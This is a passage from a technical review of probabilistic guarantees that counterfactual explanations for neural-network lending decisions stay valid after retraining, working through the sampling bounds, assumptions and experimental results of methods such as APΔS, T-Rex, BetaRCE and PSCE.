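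$$R^n \le 1 - \alpha, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln R} .$$

Marzari and colleagues use $R = 0.995$ and $\alpha = 0.999$. The formula gives 1,378.1, which they round to 1,378.

They then state the uncovered fraction, $1 - R$, as 0.05, but the correct figure is 0.005, so the certificate allows refusals in up to one model in 200. Allowing one in 20 would take only 135 draws. *Probabilistically Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2025), the extended version, repeats the slip.

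Marzari and colleagues derive the formula from the work of the statistician Samuel Wilks, who asked in 1942 how much of a population lies within the extremes of a sample. Some of them had already used his result to sample a network's inputs, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023). Take the lowest of $n$ scores and ask what fraction of all models score higher. As *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) explains, such fractions follow a Beta distribution whatever the distribution of the scores. Here its density is $n x^{n-1}$, so the fraction is at least $R$ with probability

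$$\int_R^1 n x^{n-1}\, dx = 1 - R^n .$$

If the lowest score in the sample is at least 0.5, every model with a higher score also approves, which gives the same guarantee as before.

The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a network with a million weights needs the same 1,378 draws as one with ten, although each draw takes longer. Raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% only doubles the number of draws, but cutting the uncovered fraction to a tenth takes ten times as many, and no finite number of draws brings that fraction to zero.

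In practice the test is much stricter than a 99.5% threshold. A counterfactual that is valid for 99.9% of the weights in the box passes all 1,378 draws only 25% of the time. To have an even chance of passing, it must be valid for about 99.95% of them. A rule that allows one failure would need 1,843 draws for the same guarantee, but the 99.9% counterfactual would pass 45% of the time.

At a fixed radius, a lender can store the 1,378 networks and test every applicant's counterfactual on them, as long as it did not use those networks to choose the counterfactuals. The 99.9% confidence then applies to each counterfactual separately. If 1,000 counterfactuals fell short of the target, on average at most one of them would pass the test.

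### Searching for the largest radius

APΔS can also search for the largest radius at which a counterfactual passes. It uses the same doubling and halving search as the exact check, but tests each radius with 1,378 random networks instead of a mixed-integer program. The search starts at a radius of 0.0001 and stops once it has narrowed the limit to an interval of that width. For a limit near 0.1, it needs about 20 tests, which take about 28,000 runs of the network.

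The result is practically never smaller than the exact radius $\delta^*$, the largest at which every model in the box outputs an approval. At any radius up to $\delta^*$, every sampled model outputs an approval, so the search always continues. The 2024 paper concludes that the result is at least $\delta^*$. The extended version corrects this to $\delta^* - 0.0001$ for the usual starting value, since the search can stop up to one step short. The result has no corresponding upper limit and may be far larger than $\delta^*$.

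The search also weakens the confidence. Each test has a chance of up to 0.001 of passing a radius at which less than 99.5% of the networks in the box approve the counterfactual. With 20 tests, the chance of at least one such mistake can reach 2%, so the search as a whole guarantees only 98% confidence. The true figure is usually better, because radii well above the limit almost never pass. Marzari and colleagues claim 99.9% for the radius that the search returns, but their argument covers only a single test at a radius chosen in advance.

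One simple remedy is to use 1,976 draws per test, which lowers the error of each test to 0.00005 and the total for 20 tests to 0.001. Another is to draw a fresh sample of 1,378 networks after the search ends, as Kostrzewa and Zięba did in their 2026 benchmark. The 99.9% confidence then holds again because the new draws played no part in choosing the radius.

The fresh sample will often contain a refusal, because the search tends to select radii that passed by luck. Redrawing until a sample passes would bring back the original problem. Reducing the radius slightly before the final test is better. If the margins of the sampled networks are roughly normally distributed, cutting the radius by a tenth raises the chance of passing from 50% to about 84%.

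Nuclear engineers run a reactor simulation 59 times with random inputs and treat the highest output as a limit that covers 95% of cases with 95% confidence. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, objected that a second set of 59 runs often gives a higher limit. This happens half the time, since the highest output across both sets is equally likely to come from either one. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated samples of 59. Similarly, the lowest score among 1,378 randomly perturbed networks is not a lower bound for all such networks, and another 1,378 draws will include a lower score half the time.

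Testing candidate counterfactuals one after another raises the chance that one passes by luck, just as testing one radius after another does. The APΔS generator in RobustX, a software library for robust counterfactuals, requests a counterfactual, tests it at a fixed radius and repeats this up to 1,000 times until one passes. It sends the same input each time, and the default base generator is a nearest-neighbour search, so it may well be retesting the same point. If exactly 99.5% of the weight settings in the box keep that point valid, it has a 0.1% chance of passing a single test of 1,378 fresh draws, but a 63% chance of passing at least one of 1,000 such tests.

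### Why random changes do so little

A linear model shows how different a random change is from the worst one. Let the counterfactual have 100 features, all equal to 1, and keep the bias fixed. If every weight falls by $\delta$, the margin falls by $100\delta$. If each weight instead changes by a random amount between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, most of the changes cancel. One such change has a variance of $\delta^2/3$, so the sum of 100 has a standard deviation of

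$$\delta \sqrt{100/3} \approx 5.8\,\delta .$$

Suppose the counterfactual has a margin of 1, or a score of 0.73. An exact proof is possible up to $\delta = 0.01$. For an even chance of passing all 1,378 draws, the margin must be about 3.3 standard deviations, or $19\delta$, so the sampling test typically certifies a radius of about 0.053. At that radius, the worst model in the box gives a margin of $-4.3$ and a score of 0.01.

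With $d$ features of this kind, the worst case grows in proportion to $d$ and the standard deviation in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. The sampled radius is about 5 times the exact one for 100 weights, 17 times for 1,000 and 53 times for 10,000. The same contrast appears when a network's inputs change rather than its weights. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) describes classifiers that withstand random noise fairly well but fail under small worst-case changes, and gives bounds for both cases that depend on how strongly the decision boundary curves.

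Random draws are therefore a poor way to find a model under which the counterfactual fails. Drawing one such model proves that the counterfactual is not $\Delta$-robust, but in the linear example half of all samples contain none, even at five times the exact radius. Testing the single worst corner would find one immediately.

### What 99.5% of the box means

The certificate means that, with 99.9% confidence, at least 99.5% of the box's volume consists of models that approve this counterfactual. The 99.9% measures the reliability of the sampling and the 99.5% is a share of the box, so neither is the probability that the applicant will get the loan after the next retraining.

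Marzari and colleagues treat the share of models in the box that produce a refusal as the probability of a refusal after retraining. This would be correct if retraining sampled models uniformly from the box. But if retraining tends to produce models in one small region, that region might lie entirely within the remaining 0.5%.

In high dimensions, such a region can be wide despite its small volume. A box with half the radius has $2^{-d}$ of the volume, which is already below 0.5% for eight weights. A certificate for 99.5% of a box can therefore hold even with refusals almost everywhere in the half-sized box at its centre, where a modest update would probably land. The doubling search makes this unlikely because it has already tested smaller boxes, but a single test at a fixed radius does not rule it out.

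Uniform draws also change every weight independently, whereas training produces correlated changes. Suppose the lender trains a logistic regression on one new customer who defaulted. A gradient step lowers each weight in proportion to that customer's value for the feature. If the customer has the same features as the counterfactual, all 100 weights fall by the same amount. This is the worst-case direction, which a uniform draw would almost never produce. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate in its first step, so the new weights lie close to a corner of a box around the previous ones.

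The change doesn't have to be large either. In the example with a margin of 1 and a sampled radius of 0.053, if every weight falls by a fifth of the radius, the margin drops by $20\delta$, or about 1.05, and the lender refuses. Real retraining uses many examples that push the weights in different directions, so the result will usually be less extreme. But a rise in defaults among one group of applicants would move many weights together, and the group's counterfactuals are most at risk when this happens.

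Rounding the weights to fewer bits fits the assumption better, because the rounding errors are spread fairly evenly over their range and are only weakly correlated. For a lender that only compresses its model this way, the sampled figure is a reasonable estimate of the risk.

The counting argument does not depend on the uniform distribution, so a lender could sample from a more realistic one. Getting the same guarantee by sampling retrained models would take 1,378 training runs. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) takes this approach, sampling from a space of models that the user defines.

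### Sampled and exact radii compared

Marzari and colleagues first tried APΔS on a network with one input, two hidden neurons and four weights. They asked for $R = 0.9$ with a confidence above $1 - 10^{-40}$ and used 100,000 draws, although the formula requires only 875. The search returned a radius of 0.115. Their branch-and-bound check left about 8% of the box undecided, less than the permitted 10%, so the guarantee held.

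The check was lenient, because 100,000 approvals support a much stronger claim than 90%. The extended paper lists the weights, and they allow an exact answer. The two weights into the hidden neurons are about $-0.365$ and $-0.875$, the two weights out of them are $-1.025$ and $0.81$, and the input is $-2.57$. If approval means a margin of at least zero, the lowest margin in the box is

$$2.57\left[(0.875-\delta)(0.81-\delta) - (0.365+\delta)(1.025+\delta)\right] ,$$

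which reaches zero at $\delta \approx 0.109$. At 0.115 the box therefore does contain models that refuse, though only about one in 100,000. With just four weights, the sampled radius is only about 6% larger than the exact one.

The difference was larger on real data. Marzari and colleagues used small networks and 50 counterfactuals per dataset, and ran the doubling search once with an exact MILP check and once with 1,378 draws per test. The table gives the average radius for each method.

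| Dataset | Weights and biases | Exact radius | Sampled radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 81 | 0.109 | 0.17 | 1.6 |
| Air pollution | 145 | 0.021 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| Small-business loans | 199 | 0.108 | 0.21 | 1.9 |
| Consumer credit | 371 | 0.054 | 0.15 | 2.8 |

These ratios are lower than the linear example suggests. That example gives a ratio of 4.7 for 81 weights, but it assumes that every weight affects the margin equally. If a few weights matter much more than the rest, less of the change cancels out, and the network behaves like one with fewer weights.

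The extended paper also varies $\alpha$ and $R$. With both at 0.6, two draws are enough, and the average radius on the diabetes data rises from 0.17 to 2.46. Counterfactuals generally survived retraining less often under looser settings. On the air-pollution data, however, every counterfactual survived at every setting, so that dataset cannot be used to distinguish stricter certificates from looser ones.

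To show that the method scales, Marzari and colleagues applied it to TabNet, a larger architecture for tabular data, with about 31,000 to 41,000 parameters. They replaced the MILP search for counterfactuals with a nearest-neighbour search. The method took 5 to 11 seconds on average, compared with at most 0.02 seconds for the small networks, and the time grew roughly linearly with network size up to 126,000 parameters. No exact method in the literature on counterfactuals has handled networks of this size.

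The average radius for TabNet on consumer credit was 1.8. If that exceeds the magnitude of every weight and bias in the last layer, the allowed perturbations include models that refuse everyone, so no counterfactual can have an exact certificate at that radius. The sampling test still passes because those models take up almost none of the volume.

### Distance and survival

A less strict test should allow counterfactuals that require smaller changes from the applicant. Marzari and colleagues replaced the exact check with the sampling test in the loop that Jiang and colleagues had built around the MILP method. They kept the radii of the 2022 experiments, from 0.02 to 0.11. They trained the base model on half of each dataset and the changed model on all of it, and generated 50 counterfactuals per dataset. Each cell gives the share of counterfactuals still valid on the changed model, then the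 average $\ell_1$ distance.

| Method | Diabetes | Air pollution | Small-business loans | Consumer credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP loop with sampling (APΔS) | 100%, 0.077 | 100%, 0.042 | 100%, 0.009 | 94%, 0.028 |
| MILP loop with exact check | 100%, 0.212 | 100%, 0.059 | 100%, 0.018 | 100%, 0.031 |
| Gradient loop with exact check | 100%, 0.122 | 100%, 0.084 | 92%, 0.023 | not reported |
| PROTO loop with exact check | 96%, 0.104 | 100%, 0.069 | 88%, 0.011 | 30%, 0.300 |
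| ROAR | 14%, 0.078 | 34%, 0.074 | 78%, 0.031 | 60%, 0.047 |

On all four datasets, the loop found closer counterfactuals with the sampling test than with the exact check. On the diabetes data, the distance was just over a third as large. The counterfactuals were also more plausible. On small-business loans, 72% were inliers, compared with 6% with the exact check, and on the other three datasets all were inliers.

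On consumer credit, three of the 50 counterfactuals failed after retraining, while none from the exact loop did. The reduction in distance was also smallest on this dataset, at about a tenth. Three failures are too few to establish a general difference, especially with only one changed model per dataset.

The shares for the other methods include counterfactuals that were never valid for the base model. On consumer credit, 62% of ROAR's counterfactuals were valid before retraining and 60% after, so its low share doesn't indicate poor robustness. On the diabetes data, its share fell from 82% to 14%.

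These survival figures do not test either kind of certificate, because both kinds apply only inside the boxes and retraining moved the models outside them. On every dataset, at least one weight moved further than both the radius used to generate the counterfactuals and the average sampled radius.

### Whether worst-case proof is too strict

Marzari and colleagues take these results to suggest that exact certificates may be too strict in practice. All the counterfactuals from the exact loop survived a retraining that moved the weights well beyond the certified radius. When a single unusual model makes the exact check fail, the loop has to search further away, and the applicant has to make a larger and often less plausible change.

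The evidence shows that the exact radius was conservative for these retraining runs, but not that volume is the right measure of risk. A counterfactual can stay valid after retraining moves the weights outside the certified box because they moved in a harmless direction. In that case, neither the exact radius nor the sampled one explains why it stayed valid.

Jiang and colleagues argued that earlier methods based on approximate optimisation cannot provide the formal guarantees they consider vital for trustworthy AI. APΔS does provide a formal guarantee, but it concerns the share of models that approve. Only a proof for the whole box rules out every refusal. A lender comparing thousands of candidate counterfactuals may accept a low rate of refusals in the box, but one that makes a binding promise to an applicant needs to rule them out.

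The difference also matters after retraining. If no weight has moved by more than $\delta$, an exact certificate still holds. With a sampled certificate, the new model may be one of those in the box that refuse the counterfactual, so the lender has to run each counterfactual through the new model to check. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues confine retraining to the box, but that is not enough to protect applicants with a sampled certificate.

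## Probabilistic guarantees that do not bound the weights

Two networks with very different weights can make almost the same decisions, so retraining can move a network's weights far outside a certified box without affecting applicants. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines model change by its effect on the network's scores.

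### Change measured by scores

Let $f$ be the base model and $F$ the changed model, which is random because nobody knows in advance how retraining will turn out. Hamman and colleagues call a change naturally occurring if it meets three conditions:

- **Mean:** at every input $x$, the average score over all possible changed models equals the base model's score, $\mathbb{E}[F(x)] = f(x)$.
- **Smoothness:** no changed model's score varies by more than $\gamma$ per unit of Euclidean distance between inputs. Such a $\gamma$ is a Lipschitz constant.
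- **Variance:** where there are data, the variance of $F(x)$ is at most a small constant $\nu$.

On real data, the changed model's score then differs from the base model's by at most $\sqrt{\nu}$ on average, or 0.1 for $\nu = 0.01$. The difference may be larger away from the data. None of the conditions involves the weights, so the changed model can have extra layers.

To measure how robust a counterfactual $x'$ is, Hamman and colleagues draw $k$ points $u_1, \dots, u_k$ around it from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature. They then compute a quantity they call Stability:

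$$R(x') = \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^k \Big( f(u_i) - \gamma\, \lVert x' - u_i \rVert \Big) .$$

Stability is high if the base model gives high scores throughout the neighbourhood. The subtracted term is a penalty for how much a changed model's score could differ between $u_i$ and $x'$. If $\gamma_f$ is the base model's own Lipschitz constant, their main theorem states that

$$\Pr\big[F(x') \ge R(x') - \varepsilon\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \exp\left(\frac{-k\varepsilon^2}{8(\gamma + \gamma_f)^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

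A counterfactual with $R(x') - \varepsilon \ge 0.5$ is therefore valid for the changed model with at least this probability. Hamman and colleagues use $k = 1000$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. If both Lipschitz constants are 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the probability is at least 99.96%.

The proof has four steps:

1. By smoothness, $F(x') \ge F(u_i) - \gamma \lVert x' - u_i \rVert$ for every sampled point. Averaging over the points gives a lower bound on $F(x')$ that looks like $R(x')$, but with $F(u_i)$ in place of $f(u_i)$.
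2. Let $Z$ be the average of $f(u_i) - F(u_i)$, which is the error made by swapping one for the other. For a given changed model, $Z$ depends only on the sampled points, and its Lipschitz constant as a function of all their coordinates is $(\gamma + \gamma_f)/\sqrt{k}$.
3. A function of independent normal variables with Lipschitz constant $L$ exceeds its mean by $t$ with probability at most $\exp(-t^2 / 2L^2\sigma^2)$. With many sampled points, $Z$ therefore stays close to its mean for that model.
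4. The mean condition makes $Z$ zero on average over all changed models. The theorem adds the assumption that its mean is within some $\varepsilon'$ of zero for each changed model separately. Requiring $\varepsilon > 2\varepsilon'$ leaves at least $\varepsilon/2$ for sampling error, which is why the exponent contains an 8 instead of a 2.

### What the theorem rests on

The extra assumption in the last step does most of the work. It says that every possible changed model has nearly the same average score around $x'$ as the base model. Together with smoothness, this already gives

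$$F(x') \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_u[f(u)] - \varepsilon' - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_u\lVert x' - u \rVert$$

for every changed model, with no probability involved. The probability in the theorem covers only the chance that the 1,000 sampled points misrepresent the neighbourhood. It is not the chance of a refusal after retraining, although that is how a lender would naturally read it.

Suppose the base model's score is 0.7 everywhere near $x'$, while retraining gives 0.95 or 0.45 throughout the neighbourhood with equal probability. The mean condition holds and the scores are perfectly smooth there, but half of the changed models give $x'$ the unfavourable class. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is too weak to be useful. Each changed model's score differs from the base model's by 0.25, so $\varepsilon$ must exceed 0.5, and the theorem guarantees only a score of about 0.2.

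The proof never uses the variance condition, which could give a simpler bound. By Cantelli's inequality, the mean and variance conditions alone imply

$$\Pr\big[F(x') < 0.5\big] \;\le\; \frac{\nu}{\nu + (f(x') - 0.5)^2} .$$

With a base score of 0.8 and a variance of 0.01, at most 10% of changed models refuse. This probability is over retrained models. The bound needs no Lipschitz constant, but it does need a value for $\nu$, which a lender could estimate only by retraining several times.

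The distance penalty also grows with the number of features and can make certification impossible. In $d$ dimensions, a sampled point lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d - 1/2}$ from $x'$ on average. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and 20 features this is 0.44, so with a Lipschitz constant of 1 the Stability of any counterfactual is at most 0.56. A certificate with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ then requires an average base score of at least 0.99 in the neighbourhood. The HELOC data as Hamman and colleagues prepared them have 40 features, which raises the penalty to 0.63. Stability is then at most 0.37, which is too low for any counterfactual to have a certificate.

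Hamman and colleagues suggest replacing the global Lipschitz constant with a local one, reasoning that most sampled points will be very close to $x'$. In 20 dimensions, however, fewer than one in 20,000 sampled points lies within 0.2 of $x'$, so a local constant would have to hold over a fairly large region.

Sampling from a smaller neighbourhood reduces the penalty but strengthens the extra assumption. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the neighbourhood shrinks to $x'$, and the assumption becomes what the theorem was supposed to establish, that every changed model's score at $x'$ is within $\varepsilon'$ of the base model's.

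### Whether a model is the mean of its retrainings

The mean condition is doubtful even for the simplest kind of retraining, which uses the same data and new random starting weights. The base model is then one draw from the same distribution as the retrained models. At a given input, the average score over that distribution is fixed, but the base model's score varies with the draw, so the condition can hold for every possible base model only if they all give the same score at every input. An average over many trained networks would come much closer to meeting the condition than a single network does.

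The search for a counterfactual makes this problem worse. It looks for the nearest input that the base model accepts, so it tends to find points that the base model scores higher than most retrained models do. Hamman and colleagues describe such a case, in which the base model has overfitted to a few data points and a counterfactual can have a high score and still fail after retraining. But if most retrained models reject a point that the base model scores highly, the mean condition is unlikely to hold there.

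Their measurements also suggest that retrained scores are biased against counterfactuals. If retrained scores scattered symmetrically around the base score, about half of the counterfactuals on the decision boundary would survive. When the search minimised Euclidean distance, only 13.5% survived retraining from new starting weights on HELOC, 26.6% on German credit data and 19.7% on fetal heart recordings. With the $\ell_1$ norm, 38.8% to 74.6% survived, so the bias may depend on how the search works.

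New data can also move all the scores in one direction, for example when defaults rise, and then the average changed model no longer matches the base model.

Hamman and colleagues explicitly exclude one kind of change, which they call targeted. They prove that for any model and counterfactual $x'$, someone can design a new model that agrees with the original almost everywhere but reverses the decision at or around $x'$, invalidating the counterfactual. No counterfactual is therefore safe against every model that agrees with the original on most inputs.

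This impossibility result doesn't conflict with the proofs for a box of weights, because a model that reverses the decision at a certified counterfactual must lie outside the box. A bound on smoothness also rules out the sharpest reversals. If a model's score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, it can drop from 0.8 to 0.2 only over a distance of at least 0.6, so the new model would have to differ from the old one over a sizeable region.

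### The measure used in practice

The Lipschitz constant is usually unknown, so Hamman and colleagues replace the penalty with the change in the base model's own score:

$$\hat R(x') = \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^k \Big( f(u_i) - |f(x') - f(u_i)| \Big) .$$

They acknowledge that this relaxed measure lacks the theoretical guarantee. It is always at least as lenient as the original, because the score cannot change by more than the Lipschitz constant times the distance. The difference can be large. If the score rises at a rate of 1 in one direction and is constant in all others, the average penalty is 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the original measure in 20 dimensions. The relaxed measure also depends only on the base model and gives no information about how retrained models behave.

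Two algorithms use $\hat R$. T-Rex:I starts from any counterfactual and moves it in small steps in the direction that raises $\hat R$ fastest, until $\hat R$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ or the steps run out. T-Rex:NN goes through the nearest approved training examples and returns the first whose $\hat R$ reaches $\tau$.

The tests used networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. For each dataset, Hamman and colleagues trained 100 new networks with different starting weights, removing 1% of the training data for 50 of them. The table gives the results on HELOC for the $\ell_1$ distance. The last column gives the average score of the counterfactuals, where each one scores $+1$ if it looks like real data and $-1$ if it is an outlier.

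| Method | Distance | Survival, new starting weights | Survival, 1% of data also removed | Inlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 0.40 | 38.8% | 35.2% | 0.49 |
| T-Rex:I | 1.02 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 0.38 |
| SNS | 1.20 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.30 |
| ROAR | 1.69 | 92.6% | 91.2% | 0.41 |
| Nearest approved training example | 1.91 | 51.1% | 50.3% | 0.80 |
| T-Rex:NN | 2.50 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 0.92 |

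T-Rex:I raises survival from 38.8% to 98.2% at about two and a half times the distance. On all three datasets in the main comparison, it needs less distance than SNS for similar survival. On the fetal heart recordings, both reach 100% survival with new starting weights, at a distance of 1.11 for T-Rex:I and 3.34 for SNS. Hamman and colleagues chose $\tau$ to give high survival, so these figures mainly show how much distance a given survival rate requires.

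T-Rex:NN is less convincing. On HELOC, its counterfactuals are further from the original inputs than those of T-Rex:I and remain valid less often. On the fetal heart recordings, its inlier score is $-0.33$, so most of its counterfactuals are outliers, even though each is a real training example and Hamman and colleagues describe such counterfactuals as guaranteed to be realistic.

These are good results for a heuristic, and they don't depend on the theorem. Counterfactuals with a high $\hat R$ seem to remain valid when the network is retrained from a new random initialization. The tests did not include new data from a later period.

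### Natural changes and bounded changes

Marzari and colleagues set out to prove that a guarantee for naturally occurring changes does not in general imply one for all changes within a radius $\delta$, nor vice versa. They offer one counterexample for each direction.

The first example is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and the output

$$y = \max(0, x_1) - \max(0, 0.6\,x_2) .$$

The counterfactual $(1, 0.8)$ has a score of 0.52. Suppose every weight varies uniformly within $\delta = 0.3$ of its original value, including the two weights that are zero in the base network. If the changed models were natural, their average score would also be 0.52. The first hidden neuron is always active, so its variation averages out. The second neuron's input lies between $-0.06$ and 1.02, and the ReLU raises negative inputs to zero. This slightly increases the neuron's average value, which lowers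 the average score below 0.52.

Marzari and colleagues report an average above 0.52, but an exact calculation gives 0.519875. The proof requires only that the two numbers differ, and they do. However, a difference of about 0.0001 would not matter to a lender in practice. The result also depends on sampling the box uniformly, because the mean condition concerns a distribution over models, and other distributions over the same box satisfy it.

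Their experiments show larger deviations. They took ten counterfactuals from each of three datasets (credit risk, spam and news popularity) and randomly changed the weights of a network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons. With 1,000 changed networks and $\delta = 0.05$, the score differed from the base score by 0.008 on average for credit and by 0.034 for news. At $\delta = 0.3$, the differences were 0.110 and 0.207. A statistical test rejected equal means for 50% to 100% of the counterfactuals, depending on the dataset and radius. With thousands of samples, such a test detects even trivial differences, so the sizes of the differences are more informative than the rejection rates.

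For the opposite direction, they use a model with one input and one parameter:

$$f_\theta(x) = \max\big(0,\; 0.5 - \max(0, x - \theta)\big) .$$

If $\theta$ equals the largest value in the data, every data point has a score of 0.5, and raising $\theta$ by any amount leaves these scores unchanged. No finite radius therefore covers all of these changes to $\theta$.

This example doesn't quite fit the definition, because Hamman and colleagues state the mean condition for every possible input. At $x = \theta + 0.3$, the base model's score is 0.2, and raising $\theta$ by 0.3 lifts it to 0.5. The claim is still correct, because in any ReLU network, multiplying the weights and bias into a hidden neuron by 1,000 and dividing the weights out of it by 1,000 leaves every input's score unchanged but moves the weights far outside any reasonable box.

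High Stability therefore does not imply that a counterfactual is $\Delta$-robust. Similarly, most of ST-CE's counterfactuals on HELOC survived retraining without having a certificate.

### Sampling retrained models

A lender can avoid assumptions about weights and average scores by retraining the model many times and counting how often a counterfactual remains valid. In *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski turn this count into a guarantee with a method called BetaRCE.

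The lender defines a space of admissible models by listing the changes it expects. In the experiments, these were new random seeds, new training sets drawn with replacement from the original data (bootstrap samples), or new architectures with 3 to 5 layers of 64 to 256 neurons. Retraining with settings chosen at random from the list gives a distribution $Q$ over changed models. The method seeks a counterfactual that a model drawn from $Q$ approves with probability at least $r$. Because it needs only the models' decisions, it also works for decision trees and logistic regression.

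BetaRCE treats the unknown survival probability as a random quantity with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. It starts from a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, known as the Jeffreys prior. It then trains $k$ models from $Q$ and tests the counterfactual on each. With $s$ approvals, the updated distribution is

$$\text{Beta}(0.5 + s,\; 0.5 + k - s) .$$

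For a confidence of 95%, the counterfactual passes if the 5% quantile of this distribution is at least $r$.

The main experiments used 32 models and thresholds of up to 0.9. The table shows the lower limit on the survival probability at 95% confidence for the Jeffreys prior and two alternatives.

| Calculation | No refusals in 32 | One refusal in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 0.942 | 0.884 |
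| Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | 0.913 | 0.864 |
| Exact binomial limit, no prior | 0.911 | 0.860 |

A single refusal therefore makes a counterfactual fail at a threshold of 0.9, whichever calculation the lender uses. The test is stricter than the threshold suggests, since a counterfactual that survives 95% of retrainings passes all 32 models only 19% of the time. To have an even chance of passing, it must survive about 98% of retrainings. Allowing one refusal under the Jeffreys prior would require 38 models.

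The prior matters more when there are fewer models. Under the Jeffreys prior, a counterfactual passes the test at a threshold of 0.9 if it is valid on all 18 of 18 retrained models. But a counterfactual that is valid on just under 90% of retrainings would pass 15% of the time, so the 95% posterior probability does not mean that the test passes bad counterfactuals at most 5% of the time. With 32 models, a bad counterfactual passes at most 3.4% of the time. A binomial calculation without a prior requires 29 models to keep this rate below 5%.

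Stępka and colleagues also provide a table of the number of models users need. They say it uses the Jeffreys prior, but its figures match a uniform prior and a two-sided interval, which would require 35 models in this case. The discrepancy is conservative and only leads users to train extra models.

### Searching with the same models

BetaRCE starts from a counterfactual produced by another method, samples points in a growing sphere around it, and returns the nearest one that passes its test. It tests every candidate on the same 32 models. As with APΔS, the stated confidence does not apply to the returned counterfactual, because the search selected it for passing on those same models.

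The nearest point that all 32 models approve tends to lie close to the decision boundary of at least one of them. With a single feature, that point would be at the strictest of the 32 models' thresholds, and a new model would have a stricter threshold with probability 1 in 33. With many features, the point can lie on the boundaries of several models at once, which can make a new model more likely to reject it.

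This effect appears substantial in the measured survival rates. After 32 approvals, the Jeffreys prior gives an expected survival probability of 98.5%. At a threshold of 0.9, average survival on newly trained models ranged from 84.7% to 93.7%, depending on the type of change and the method that supplied the starting point. Three of the six averages were below 90%, although the new models came from the same distribution as the 32. Stępka and colleagues attribute the shortfalls they discuss to the confidence level, but 95% confidence should produce only occasional failures. Reusing the models during the search seems a more likely cause.

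The remedy is again a fresh sample, here a second set of 32 retrained models used only to test the final counterfactuals.

On HELOC, BetaRCE at a threshold of 0.9 raised survival under new seeds from 75.2% to 90.2%, while the average $\ell_1$ distance grew only from 2.78 to 2.91. With bootstrap samples, survival rose from 79.4% to 88.0% and the distance rose to 4.50. RobX, an older method that samples the base model's scores around the counterfactual much as T-Rex does, reached 95.7% in the bootstrap test at a distance of 3.94. It gives no probability of survival, and its results depended heavily on its settings, but it needed no retraining.

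The guarantee also depends on whether the lender has listed the right changes. In one set of experiments, only 80.5% of counterfactuals built for new seeds survived when tested on bootstrap samples. Those built for new architectures survived new seeds 92% to 93% of the time. Stępka and colleagues note that the guarantee does not cover changes outside the chosen space. A bootstrap sample contains only customers the lender already has, so it cannot represent next year's applicants if they behave differently.

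Kostrzewa et al. object that BetaRCE takes too much computation, because it has to query all its models for every candidate. Their method, CROCE, averages the scores of 40 retrained models once for each training example. It then trains a generative model of the data at each level of this average and searches for a nearby counterfactual that is typical of a high level. The user sets the minimum average. The abstract describes this minimum as the share of models that must agree, but an average of 0.9 guarantees only that at least 80% of the models approve. Whether a counterfactual reaches the minimum depends on how well the generative model has learned the data, and Kostrzewa et al. say that validity is not formally guaranteed.

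### A Bayesian bound on the update

Duell and Fan start from a model that already has a distribution over its weights. A Bayesian neural network stores a mean and a variance for each weight and averages its scores over random draws from them. Let $p_1$ be the distribution over weights before an update, $p_2$ the one after it, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ the average scores of the counterfactual. Their bound is

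$$\pi_2 \;\ge\; \pi_1 - 2\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_2 \,\Vert\, p_1)} ,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

The difference between the two averages is the integral of the score times $p_2 - p_1$. Scores are at most 1, so this integral is at most the total area between the two distributions, which Pinsker's inequality bounds by the square-root term. The argument holds for any two distributions, so the lender doesn't need the true Bayesian answer, provided it averages over the distributions it has.

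The search method PSCE looks for counterfactuals with an average score of at least 0.95 and a variance of at most 0.01. For the average to stay above 0.5, the bound requires a divergence of at most $(0.95 - 0.5)^2/2 = 0.101$. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the averages can differ by at most half the area between the distributions. The factor of 2 in front of the square root is therefore unnecessary, and removing it raises the permitted divergence to 0.405.

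Either limit allows only a very small update. If the variances stay the same, the divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts in the means, with each shift measured in standard deviations of that weight. A divergence of 0.101 then allows a total shift, in the Euclidean norm, of 0.45 standard deviations across all the weights. If a network has 10,000 weights and they all shift equally, each can move by at most 0.0045 standard deviations. The sharper bound doubles these shifts. Although the bound sets no radius in advance, it allows far less movement than most of the boxes do in a network with many weights.

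Duell and Fan trained a network on 95% of a breast cancer dataset and added the rest in steps of 1%, updating only the last layer with a learning rate of 0.00001. The divergence at each step was between 0.0001 and 0.0005, at most 1/200 of the limit. The bound guaranteed average scores of 0.969 to 0.983, and the actual scores were between 0.997 and 1.000. Duell and Fan conclude that the learning rate must be small for the bound to be meaningful. They did not test the bound on a network retrained from new starting weights.

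A second theorem bounds the variance after the update by the old bound plus $6\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. At a divergence of 0.101 this adds 1.35, which makes the bound useless because the variance of a score between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. For the largest update in the breast cancer test, the bound rises from 0.01 to 0.10.

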